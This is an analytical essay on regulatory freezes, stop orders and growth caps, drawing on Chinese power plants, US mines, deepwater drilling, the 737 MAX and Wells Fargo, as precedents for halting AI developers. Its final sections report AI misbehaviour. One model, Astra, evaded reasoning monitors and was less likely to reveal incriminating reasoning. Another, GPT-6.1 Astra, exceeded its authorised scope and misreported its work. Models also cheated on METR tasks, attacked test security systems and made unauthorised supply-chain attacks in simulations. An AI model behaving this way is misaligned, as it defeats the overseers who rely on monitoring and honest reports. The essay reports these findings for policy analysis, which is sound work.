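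The power groups had built plants and started running them without the assessment the law required. They could build nothing new until they had fixed the problems at their existing plants, according to Xinhua's *Power producers ordered to meet environmental standards before expanding* (2007). Datang said it would start closing a 50-megawatt plant in Tangshan the day after the announcement. A month later it was still discussing how to close it, because its subsidiary there helped heat 14 million square metres of housing.

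SEPA lifted the freeze on Huaneng and Guodian in March, just over two months after imposing it. Shanghai Daily's *Nation lifts ban on power projects* (2007) reported that the two groups had shut their polluting units, mostly small generators and those without sulphur-removal equipment, and had punished the officials responsible. Each new project still had to meet environmental standards individually.

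Press reports disagree about which of the companies' new projects the freeze covered. The January reports describe a halt to all of them, while Shanghai Daily wrote in March that SEPA had barred the companies only from new projects in the four cities. The narrower order would have been much weaker, because a power group could still have built in other cities. The January reports are probably right about what SEPA announced, since China Daily quoted Pan as saying that the agency would halt "all new projects launched by the four plants and in the four cities". The quote does not show how SEPA applied the order over the following weeks.

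If the broad version is correct, this is the closest precedent for freezing an AI developer's new projects. SEPA let the groups keep selling electricity from most of their existing plants but withheld approval for new ones, which gave them a reason to fix the old plants quickly. A regulator could likewise let a developer keep serving its current customers while refusing it new releases or training runs until it corrected a failure. But SEPA could do this because every new plant in China already needed its approval. A regulator could not freeze training runs in the same way where developers don't need permission to begin them.

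### How the Chinese freeze became law

Approval freezes soon became routine. Zhu Xiao, a law professor at Renmin University, counted 120 of them by July 2015, according to Dialogue Earth's *EIA regulation becomes key weapon in local fights to curb pollution*. The national ministry or its predecessor had imposed 48, provinces 67 and cities five. The earliest dated from 2006, when a diesel leak from a power plant shut the waterworks of Luzhou, in Sichuan. The province stopped approving new projects there for 62 days, except those meant to reduce pollution. The article also describes the legislation that followed. The water pollution law and a regulation on planning first allowed freezes in regions that exceeded their emissions caps. Article 44 of the revised Environmental Protection Law, in force from January 2015, extended this to regions that missed air or water quality targets.

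Article 44 covers regions, but a lower-ranking rule from the environment ministry on emission quotas for new projects, *建设项目主要污染物排放总量指标审核及管理暂行办法*, also applies company-wide. If a region or an enterprise missed the previous year's target for reducing a pollutant, the authorities suspend approval of its projects that would emit more of it. The trigger is a published number, which is a firmer basis than Pan's list of offenders. The rule also requires offsets. In a city whose air missed the standard in the previous year, a new plant must normally obtain cuts worth twice its own emissions. China applies this ratio because the air missed the standard, whereas the United States uses it to penalize a state's failure to plan. Regions with the worst air, such as the one around Beijing, may sell their cuts to other places but may not buy cuts from outside, so a company can't justify a new plant there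 by closing one far away.

In practice, officials went beyond these texts. Article 44 covers only projects that would add to emissions of key pollutants, but in June 2015 the ministry stopped approvals for every construction project in the city of Binzhou. The law gives this power to departments at the provincial level and above, but city and district bureaus also used it. Zhu thought local governments should not issue such orders. Cao Mingde, who helped draft the amended law, replied that they were merely being stricter than the law required. The ministry published draft procedures in 2008 but never adopted them. In March 2026 China adopted an Ecological and Environmental Code, which widens impact assessment from pollution to whole ecosystems, according to Zhu and Jin's *China's Ecological and Environmental Code*.

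The freezes certainly held up investment, but there is less evidence on whether they cleaned the air. By June 2015 a freeze in the city of Anyang had lasted 223 days and delayed 118 projects worth nearly 10 billion yuan. Zhu and her colleagues judged the method effective to some extent based on case studies, but the results were mixed. In 2013 Shandong province froze approvals for air-polluting projects in part of Binzhou, and in 2014 it did so again because the air had got worse.

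### What happened to plants and jobs

The American evidence is much better, because counties move in and out of nonattainment and economists can compare polluting plants in nonattainment counties with plants in the same industry elsewhere. They measure the combined effect of permits, technology, offsets and inspections, so none of the figures below isolates the effect of the construction ban.

Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson (2000), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries*, followed plants from 1963 to 1992 in several industries that contribute to ozone. In nonattainment counties, the number of new plants fell by 26 to 45 percent relative to counties that met the standard. Over time, the stock of polluting plants shifted towards the cleaner counties.

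In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002), Michael Greenstone used 1.75 million plant observations from the manufacturing census to compare the growth of polluting plants in nonattainment counties with that of similar plants elsewhere. He estimated that between 1972 and 1987 the nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output (in 1987 dollars) relative to the others.

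Losses measured "relative to the others" can overstate the national loss, because some jobs may have moved to the counties used for comparison. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 jobs in an industry, and stricter rules in one cause a firm to move 100 jobs to the other. The counties now have 900 and 1,100 jobs, a gap of 200, although the country has lost none. If the 100 jobs had disappeared altogether, the gap would have been only 100. Greenstone recognised the problem, and his totals are not an estimate of the country's losses from the Clean Air Act. A comparison of AI developers in strict and lenient jurisdictions would have the same flaw, and a training run may be easier to move than a steelworks.

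One way around this is to track individual workers. Reed Walker's *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (2013) used records linking workers to employers to study plants that came under stricter rules after the 1990 amendments. Over the following years, the average worker in a newly regulated sector lost a total equal to 20 percent of their annual earnings before the change. Nearly all of the losses fell on workers who left their firms. The losses came to more than $5.4 billion, which Walker considered small compared with the estimated benefits of the amendments. Because he could see what workers earned in their next jobs, work that moved to another county did not count as lost if the workers found equally good pay.

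Rema Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, tracked American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that the regulations led the affected firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The most heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries, so they were not simply seeking the weakest rules. Liu, Wang and Reiner (2025), in *Evidence of Firm-level Pollution Leakage Resulting from Clean Air Policy in China*, examined whether 390 listed companies in polluting industries shifted their investments towards less-regulated regions of the country after its 2013 clean-air policy.

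Comparisons of productivity can also understate the cost of regulation, and normally will if they measure only the net effect. Viard and colleagues (2023) point out that regulation imposes costs on a firm but also gives its workers cleaner air, which makes them healthier and more productive. They try to separate the two effects by comparing firms close to the boundaries between strictly and loosely regulated areas, since workers on either side breathe much the same air.

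### What happened to the air

*Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970* (Chay and Greenstone, 2003) studies the first year of the nonattainment rules. It compares counties just above the federal limit for airborne particles with counties just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. Between 1971 and 1972, pollution and infant deaths both fell more in the counties above the limit. The paper estimates that each 1 percent fall in particles reduced infant mortality by 0.5 percent, and that the law prevented about 1,300 infant deaths in 1972.

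The results for other pollutants are less impressive. Henderson (1996), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation*, found that nonattainment status improved a county's ozone readings by 3 to 8 percent. Sulphur dioxide fell by about 80 percent over three decades, but Greenstone (2004), in *Did the Clean Air Act Cause the Remarkable Decline in Sulfur Dioxide Concentrations?*, found that nonattainment status played only a minor part.

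The drop in infant deaths in 1972 is strong evidence for regulating polluters, but it provides almost no support for freezing new plants. The offset policy began in 1976 and the construction ban in 1979, so the improvement must have come mostly from plants that already existed. Strict rules for new plants can even keep old ones open. Becker and Henderson found that plants built before the regulations survived longer because any replacement had to meet the tougher standard.

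Freezing an AI developer's releases would create a similar problem, because customers would keep using the old model with any flaws the new one would have fixed. Sichuan's first freeze dealt with this by exempting projects that would reduce pollution. A freeze on an AI developer would need the same kind of exemption for updates that repair the safeguards on a model already in use.

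## Stop orders and growth caps on single firms

China's environment agency pressured four power companies by refusing them new projects. American regulators have put similar pressure on firms with stop orders and growth caps. A stop order halts an activity until the firm corrects a fault. A growth cap lets the firm keep operating, but not beyond its present size or pace. The agency that inspects American mines had the power to issue stop orders against repeat offenders for more than thirty years before it managed to use that power.

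### The power to empty a mine

In March 1976, methane explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. Inspectors had cited the mine many times for serious violations, and each time the operator had fixed the fault and then let it recur. Congress responded in 1977 by giving the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) a new power to deal with such operators. MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013) sets out how the power works.

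MSHA first notifies the operator of a pattern of serious violations, meaning ones that could contribute substantially to a safety or health hazard. If inspectors find another serious violation within 90 days, they issue a withdrawal order, which requires everyone except the people fixing the problem to leave the affected part of the mine until it is fixed. Each serious violation after that brings another withdrawal order. The rest of the mine can usually keep working. The process ends if an inspection of the whole mine finds no serious violations, or if 90 days pass after the notice without a withdrawal order, according to MSHA's website.

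The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) reports that MSHA took nearly 13 years to write the regulations for this power and added two limits that Congress had not asked for. MSHA would count only citations that had become final, after any appeal, and it would warn operators and give them time to improve before issuing a notice. It justified both limits by the severity of the sanction. District offices then screened their mines every year for almost 17 years without ever putting one on pattern status.

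After three fatal accidents in 2006, three officials, including the head of MSHA, built a national scoring model. They tried different combinations of criteria until they had a list of mines they thought they could defend. Between 2007 and 2009, the model identified 89 mines. MSHA dropped 21 of them, ten because managers had limited the number of mines per field office to save staff time, and warned the other 68. District managers recommended nine of those for a pattern notice, but MSHA enforced the power against none. In six of the nine cases, government lawyers or the commission that hears appeals had the citations downgraded. MSHA did issue one notice, in 2008, but it failed because citations were downgraded.

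A warned operator could avoid the notice by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30 percent or by reaching the national average. It got extra time if it submitted any written plan. Some plans were only a page long, and MSHA did not check whether operators carried them out.

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) then discovered that a software error had left the mine off its latest list of mines to warn. The auditors ran the same program on data from May 2010, and it listed 12 coal mines. A corrected version listed 16, which showed that MSHA's version had missed five mines and wrongly included one. The published criteria were also wrong. They set the threshold for underground mines at "at least" 20 serious citations, but the software required more than 20.

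The auditors blamed a lack of leadership and priority, but their evidence also suggests that officials added protections for operators because the sanction was so harsh, and that each protection gave operators another way to avoid it. Government lawyers expected operators to challenge notices, so they reviewed the underlying citations, and on their advice MSHA sometimes stopped classing a violation as serious. A defender of MSHA could reply that the warnings worked, so the agency seldom needed to go further, much as McCarthy argued about clean-air sanctions, but that depends on operators believing that the sanction would follow, and after three decades they had little reason to.

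### What changed in 2013, and whether mines became safer

MSHA first placed mines on pattern status in 2011, according to the trade magazine Safety+Health. The 2013 rule then removed both limits that the agency had imposed on itself. One of them, the requirement to wait for final citations, had become a much bigger obstacle by then because operators contested far more citations after penalties rose in 2007. The backlog of contested cases grew from about 1,000 at the end of 2005 to 10,730, and the average contest took 601 days in 2011, up from 214 in 2005. An operator that contested every citation could keep its recent violations out of the count for well over a year.

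MSHA now counts citations as inspectors issue them. It has replaced the warning with a web page where an operator can enter its mine's number and see, month by month, which criteria the mine has met. The numerical criteria are also on the website rather than in the rule, so the agency can adjust them without a full rulemaking. Operators objected to this "moving target" and argued that the Constitution entitled them to a hearing before such a severe sanction. MSHA answered that an operator could get a hearing within days of a withdrawal order. ISHN's *MSHA issues first POV notices under new rule* (2013) reported that the agency issued notices to three mines that October. One of the three, Brody Mining, challenged the rule, and the majority of the appeals commission (Jordan, Young and colleagues) upheld it as valid on its face in 2014.

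There is little evidence on whether the power prevents injuries. Of the warned mines that stayed open until the next evaluation, 94 percent cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30 percent, but about a fifth of all warned mines had worsened enough within roughly two years to warrant a second warning. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because MSHA chose these mines after an unusually bad period. MSHA reported that injuries at warned mines also generally fell the following year, but acknowledged that its data showed no direct statistical correlation between citations and injuries. Its figure of 1,796 injuries prevented over ten years is a projection based on the warned mines. *Data Mining Mining Data*, which examined MSHA's enforcement in general, estimated over 200 versions of a statistical model for underground coal mines and mostly found no significant effect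 on safety. None of these figures isolates the effect of a pattern notice or of the withdrawal orders that follow it.

### A halt to deepwater drilling

On 20 April 2010, fifteen days after Upper Big Branch, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil poured from BP's well for almost three months. The Interior Department responded far more broadly than MSHA, which had been too cautious with one mine. At the end of May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which applied to every company even though only one rig had exploded. The order halted work on 33 exploratory wells and suspended new permits, but wells already producing oil could continue. It had an end date, but a company could not resume drilling early by proving its own rig safe.

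Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the drilling companies, sued. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. He thought the moratorium was probably arbitrary because the department had inferred from one rig's failure that every other rig was dangerous, and had not explained why it chose 500 feet as the cutoff. Its safety report also gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, when several had publicly disagreed with it.

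An appeals court refused to put the injunction on hold, so Salazar withdrew the order and issued another on 12 July. This one defined the suspended drilling by equipment rather than depth, mainly by the type of blowout preventer (the stack of valves that seals a well in an emergency). Salazar justified it at much greater length, citing drilling safety, the industry's ability to contain a blowout and the shortage of equipment for cleaning up a second spill. The new order covered nearly the same wells, and the rigs of Hornbeck's customers stayed idle even though Hornbeck had won in court. Judge Feldman later held the department in contempt, but the appeals court overturned that ruling in 2012.

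The department took only twenty days to replace an order that a court had found badly reasoned. A regulator that expects to freeze AI systems in an emergency could prepare most of its reasoning beforehand, including why the order covers some developers and not others.

Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, but drilling did not restart. Companies first had to comply with new rules on well design and blowout preventers. They also had to show that they could contain a deepwater blowout, and the industry was still building the equipment for that. The government approved the first well under these requirements on 28 February 2011. It had written the requirements during the freeze, so companies spent another four and a half months meeting them after the freeze officially ended.

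Estimates of the job losses from the moratorium varied widely. The Interior Department internally estimated about 23,000. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, predicted about 8,000 on the Gulf Coast and 12,000 nationwide. In September 2010 a group of federal agencies estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, partly because rig owners had kept more of their crews than expected. The economist Joseph Aldy later compared employment along the coast before and after the spill, and found that jobs and wages had risen in Louisiana's oil-producing parishes. The heavy net losses predicted for those parishes therefore never appeared, but the moratorium may still have done some harm, because BP's spending on the clean-up presumably accounts for some of the rise.

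### The 737 MAX, grounded and then capped

Aviation regulators have used both a stop order and a growth cap on Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production*. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the flight-control software.

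China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA announced that evening that it saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March after satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents. Foreign regulators treated two crashes of a new model within five months as sufficient reason to ground it. The FAA waited for evidence of a common cause, which in effect put the burden of proof on the regulator. That delay kept the MAX flying in the United States for two days after China grounded it.

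The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Manufacturing Today's *737 Max production climbs as FAA signals confidence in Boeing*. It stopped flights but not manufacturing, so Boeing kept building aircraft it couldn't deliver and had about 400 in storage when it suspended production in January 2020. The FAA lifted the order that November, after approving new software, wiring changes and extra pilot training. It had published no list of required changes when it grounded the aircraft. The EU lifted its ban in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until 2023.

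In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. It was missing four key bolts, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025). The FAA grounded similar aircraft for about three weeks of inspections and let those that passed fly again. This time the fault lay in Boeing's factories, not in the design, so the FAA capped production of all MAX models at 38 a month, roughly Boeing's output at the time, while the company improved its quality control.

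The FAA and Boeing then agreed on six indicators, and AirInsight, an aviation news site, reported that they reviewed them monthly before any increase. Boeing's safety and quality plan of May 2024 lists them:

- the share of factory workers rated proficient;
- shortages of parts from suppliers;
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly;
- hours of rework caused by faulty parts from Boeing's own fabrication plants;
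- jobs left unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory;
- quality faults that earlier checks failed to catch.

These indicators measure how well the factory works. They don't directly measure whether the aircraft are safe, but they change quickly enough to guide a monthly decision, and crashes are far too rare for that. Their weakness is that the company under the cap helped choose them. The FAA also relied on its own inspectors, who extensively reviewed the production lines before it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025).

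The FAA approved a 737 MAX production rate of 47 a month in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026). Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) reported that the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, expected to reach that rate within a couple of months. By the autumn, Boeing was taking longer because wing production had lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX at 47 a*. Boeing's next target is 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

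The cap probably cost Boeing little at first, because a strike and the company's own slowdown kept output well below 38 for much of 2024. Boeing did not return to that rate until spring 2025. Boeing had also replaced its chief executive and was under heavy pressure from airlines, so the cap probably doesn't account for all the improvements.

### Seven years at the same size

The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo was far more expensive. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025) cites a statement by Janet Yellen, then head of the Fed, that the bank would not expand until it could do so safely. The bank also had to replace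 four directors in 2018, according to a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats.

The order set out the conditions for lifting the cap. The bank had to improve its governance and risk management and have an outside party review the improvements, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). Wells Fargo (2025) describes requirements covering the effectiveness of its board and its programmes for compliance and operational risk. The outside review was originally due by the end of September 2018. The Fed did not lift the cap until 3 June 2025, more than six years later.

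Comparing Wells Fargo with Bank of America gives a rough estimate of how much growth the cap prevented. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, Bank of America's assets grew 43 percent, from $2.28 trillion to $3.26 trillion. At that rate, Wells Fargo's assets would have grown from $1.95 trillion to $2.79 trillion, but it ended 2024 with $1.93 trillion, about $860 billion less. The cap did not cause all of that gap, since the scandal would have driven away some business anyway. The cap also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. When small firms needed emergency loans during the pandemic, the Fed had to exempt those loans from the cap so that Wells Fargo could make them.

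The bank's chief executive left in 2019, and his successor, Charlie Scharf, replaced most of the senior managers. By its own account, the bank added about 10,000 people in risk and control jobs and spent some $2.5 billion a year more on that work than in 2018. The cap gave the bank a strong reason to satisfy the Fed, but other regulators had also imposed orders, so the changes weren't all due to the cap. The cap didn't end misconduct. The House Democrats' letter lists later penalties, including a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients.

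### Choosing between a stop and a cap

A stop order does most of its damage at once, to the firm and to everyone who relies on it, while a growth cap does almost no damage on the first day and more each year. Without the cap, a firm growing by 5 percent a year would be 5 percent larger after one year and 41 percent larger after seven. A regulator can therefore impose a cap with less fear of causing layoffs or stranding customers, and can keep it in force while the firm makes slow changes to its management. But the firm also has less reason to hurry, at least at the beginning.

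A growth cap suits a firm whose controls are too weak for it to expand but whose existing business is acceptably safe. If the existing product may be dangerous, a cap does not remove the danger. In 2019, Boeing's 737 MAX had a defect that could cause any of the planes to crash, and limiting production to 38 a month would not have protected passengers on the planes already in service.

For AI, the regulator would also have to decide what to cap. Aircraft and bank assets are easy to count, and each addition brings roughly as much risk as the last. A developer's users and spending on computing power can also be counted, but a single dangerous model could do enormous harm with few users and no further spending. A limit on capability makes more sense. It would apply to more capable models as China's freeze on the power companies applied to new plants. If the fault were in a model already on sale,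 the regulator would need a stop order.

Either instrument works better when the firm knows from the start how it can end. Mine operators complained that pattern status would be practically impossible to escape. MSHA replied that between 2010 and early 2012, inspectors had found no serious violation in 54 percent of complete inspections, though only 24 percent in underground coal mines. At 24 percent, an average underground coal mine inspected once a quarter would need about four inspections (1 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 4.2), or roughly a year, to get a clean one. A mine with a pattern of violations would probably take longer, unless it went 90 days without a withdrawal order. Those terms are harsh, but an operator can work them out before it is in trouble, whereas the drilling companies had nothing comparable to plan around in May 2010.

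Firms learn to meet precise conditions only briefly, as some warned mines did, while vague conditions can keep a firm waiting for years. The Fed dealt with this by releasing Wells Fargo in two stages. It lifted the cap once the bank had made the improvements and an outsider had reviewed them, then ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review and proof that the new programme was effective (Federal Reserve, 2026). An AI regulator could likewise lift a freeze when the developer's repaired safeguards passed their tests, but continue closer inspections until months of actual use had confirmed the result.

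| Case | What triggers the order? | Who decides? | What does it stop? | How long does it last? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines with a pattern of violations | Serious violations, measured against published criteria | MSHA, with appeal to a commission | Work in the affected part of the mine, after each new serious violation | No fixed term | A clean inspection of the whole mine, or 90 days without a withdrawal order |
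| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | One blowout, with no threshold set beforehand | Interior Secretary, after a court blocked his first order | Drilling of new wells, but not production from existing ones | Six months planned, about four and a half in force | At first only a date, later compliance with new safety rules |
| 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | Two crashes and evidence linking them | FAA, after regulators abroad had acted | Flights, but not manufacturing | 20 months | FAA approval of new software, wiring and training |
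| 737 MAX production cap, 2024 | A door plug without its bolts, and wider quality problems | FAA | Output above 38 a month, then 42, then 47 | No fixed term | Stepwise increases, based on six indicators and FAA reviews |
| Wells Fargo asset cap, 2018 | Fake accounts and weak risk controls | Federal Reserve | Growth beyond the bank's assets at the end of 2017 | No fixed term, just over seven years in practice | Better governance and risk management, with an outside review |

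## Deciding that an AI developer has failed a safety threshold

The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets in dollars, and the FAA capped Boeing's production in aircraft per month, which left little room to argue about whether either firm had exceeded its limit. AI safety has no comparable unit. A regulator could set a threshold for what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, whether the developer follows its own procedures, or how much harm to expect. Each threshold needs different evidence, and some would be far easier for a developer to contest.

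### What a threshold can measure

Capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for developing and releasing risky models, sets a High and a Critical level for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it can do all the laboratory work through connected equipment without a human. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

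A safeguard threshold would limit how often the protections fail. For example, a regulator might require that no more than 1 percent of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help) succeed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (first published in December 2025, revised in 2026) and found no such measurable limit in any of them. They recommend pairing safeguard thresholds with capability thresholds, so that a model with a given capability must have safeguards of a given strength. That seems right, because a developer fails when its safeguards are too weak for what its model can do, not simply when the model becomes very capable.

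Procedural failures are the easiest to prove. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish those results. An inspector could confirm in minutes that the card was missing. But a developer can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, just as American states with approved clean-air plans could still have polluted air.

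Expected harm, the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity, is the measure closest to what the public cares about, but none of the twelve companies uses it. For misuse, xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that probability, the figures aren't enough to decide any case, since almost every powerful technology has some chance of contributing to a hundred deaths.

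### How firmly developers have promised to stop

Stelling and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, scored twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. One criterion was whether the company had clearly committed to halting development if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50 percent on it, and the other eight scored 25 or less.

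Even the four leaders made limited commitments. OpenAI's promise to halt development does not cover withdrawing a model already on sale. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not have to stop if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The companies were much clearer about how they decide whether to go ahead, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent on this measure.

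Anthropic had promised to pause training more capable models if it could not meet its own safety requirements. It dropped this unilateral pledge in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind when they weakened their frameworks. The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

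If every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a reasonable complaint about voluntary promises and a good argument for a rule that binds all the companies.

Some companies also rewrote their thresholds as their models got better. OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. In April 2025, it announced that it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". xAI's draft framework contained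 specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and xAI left them out of the final framework it published the next month. A law that enforced companies' own frameworks would have to restrict when companies could change them.

SaferAI graded what the companies had written, and a company may be stricter in practice than on paper. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. These are good reasons not to treat the ranking as a measure of safety. They matter less for deciding whether the documents could support a freeze, because a regulator could enforce only what a company had committed to.

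### OpenAI's first Critical model

The most important test of these policies so far came in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. On 18 August, it still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

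A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control from an ordinary user's account.

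This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but it does not necessarily meet the written definition. The experts' findings concerned a browser and an operating system, while the definition's first condition refers to "many" systems and flaws of all severities. OpenAI read its own threshold cautiously, but a company fighting a government order would have a strong incentive to read the same words narrowly, and its lawyers could plausibly defend that reading.

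Reaching Critical led to a delay of several weeks. OpenAI paused some training, postponed parts of Astra's development and release, and strengthened its safeguards until it judged them sufficient. The 2025 framework had described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones, so OpenAI had to decide what was sufficient during the delay. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The Interior Department similarly wrote the conditions for deepwater drilling during the 2010 moratorium, but OpenAI wrote the conditions for itself and decided whether it had met them.

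In the released version of Astra, only a small group of testers initially got the most advanced cyber features, which OpenAI planned to extend later to people defending computer systems. OpenAI also added monitors that could pause or stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

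In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other filters to catch some of the requests the model didn't refuse. Nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5 percent was a pass, because OpenAI had published no pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 version, had objected that the framework was not much of a commitment because its safeguards sections generally gave no level of assurance.

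As a safeguard, OpenAI monitors a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to do something forbidden. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers pushed it to try. OpenAI released Astra anyway, having found that it was less likely to break safety restrictions overall. A regulator with a minimum standard for each safeguard would have had to refuse the release if monitoring fell below its minimum. If the regulator instead had a single standard for all the safeguards together, it would have had to decide whether Astra's better compliance with restrictions made up for the weaker monitoring.

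### The model that OpenAI withheld

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

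The fault may have come partly from an improvement in the new model, which was less prone than earlier ones to become "lazy" when a task was difficult. OpenAI had to choose between making a model more persistent and making sure it did not take unsafe or unauthorised actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI released the model that had reached its highest published risk level but withheld a later one for misleading users and exceeding its instructions, faults for which the company's 2025 framework set no measurable limit. Both decisions may have been correct. The second left OpenAI without a major product the day before its annual developer conference, which is good evidence that a company will sometimes stop without being ordered to. But outsiders had no published limit to help them predict that decision, and they could not have demanded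 it if OpenAI had chosen to release the model.

### Why test results are open to dispute

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours, this scoring choice could have determined whether the model exceeded it.

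Either way of scoring cheating is defensible. A model that exploits a flaw in the test hasn't done the task, so METR could count the run as a failure. But finding the flaw also takes skill, and a model that gets results by breaking rules may be what worries the regulator. A published threshold would need to specify before anyone runs the test how cheating will be scored, since afterwards each side would know which method favoured it.

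Testers can also disagree because they set different tasks. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking problems and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations. These results don't contradict each other, but a developer contesting a freeze would cite whichever one favoured its model, and the regulator would cite the other.

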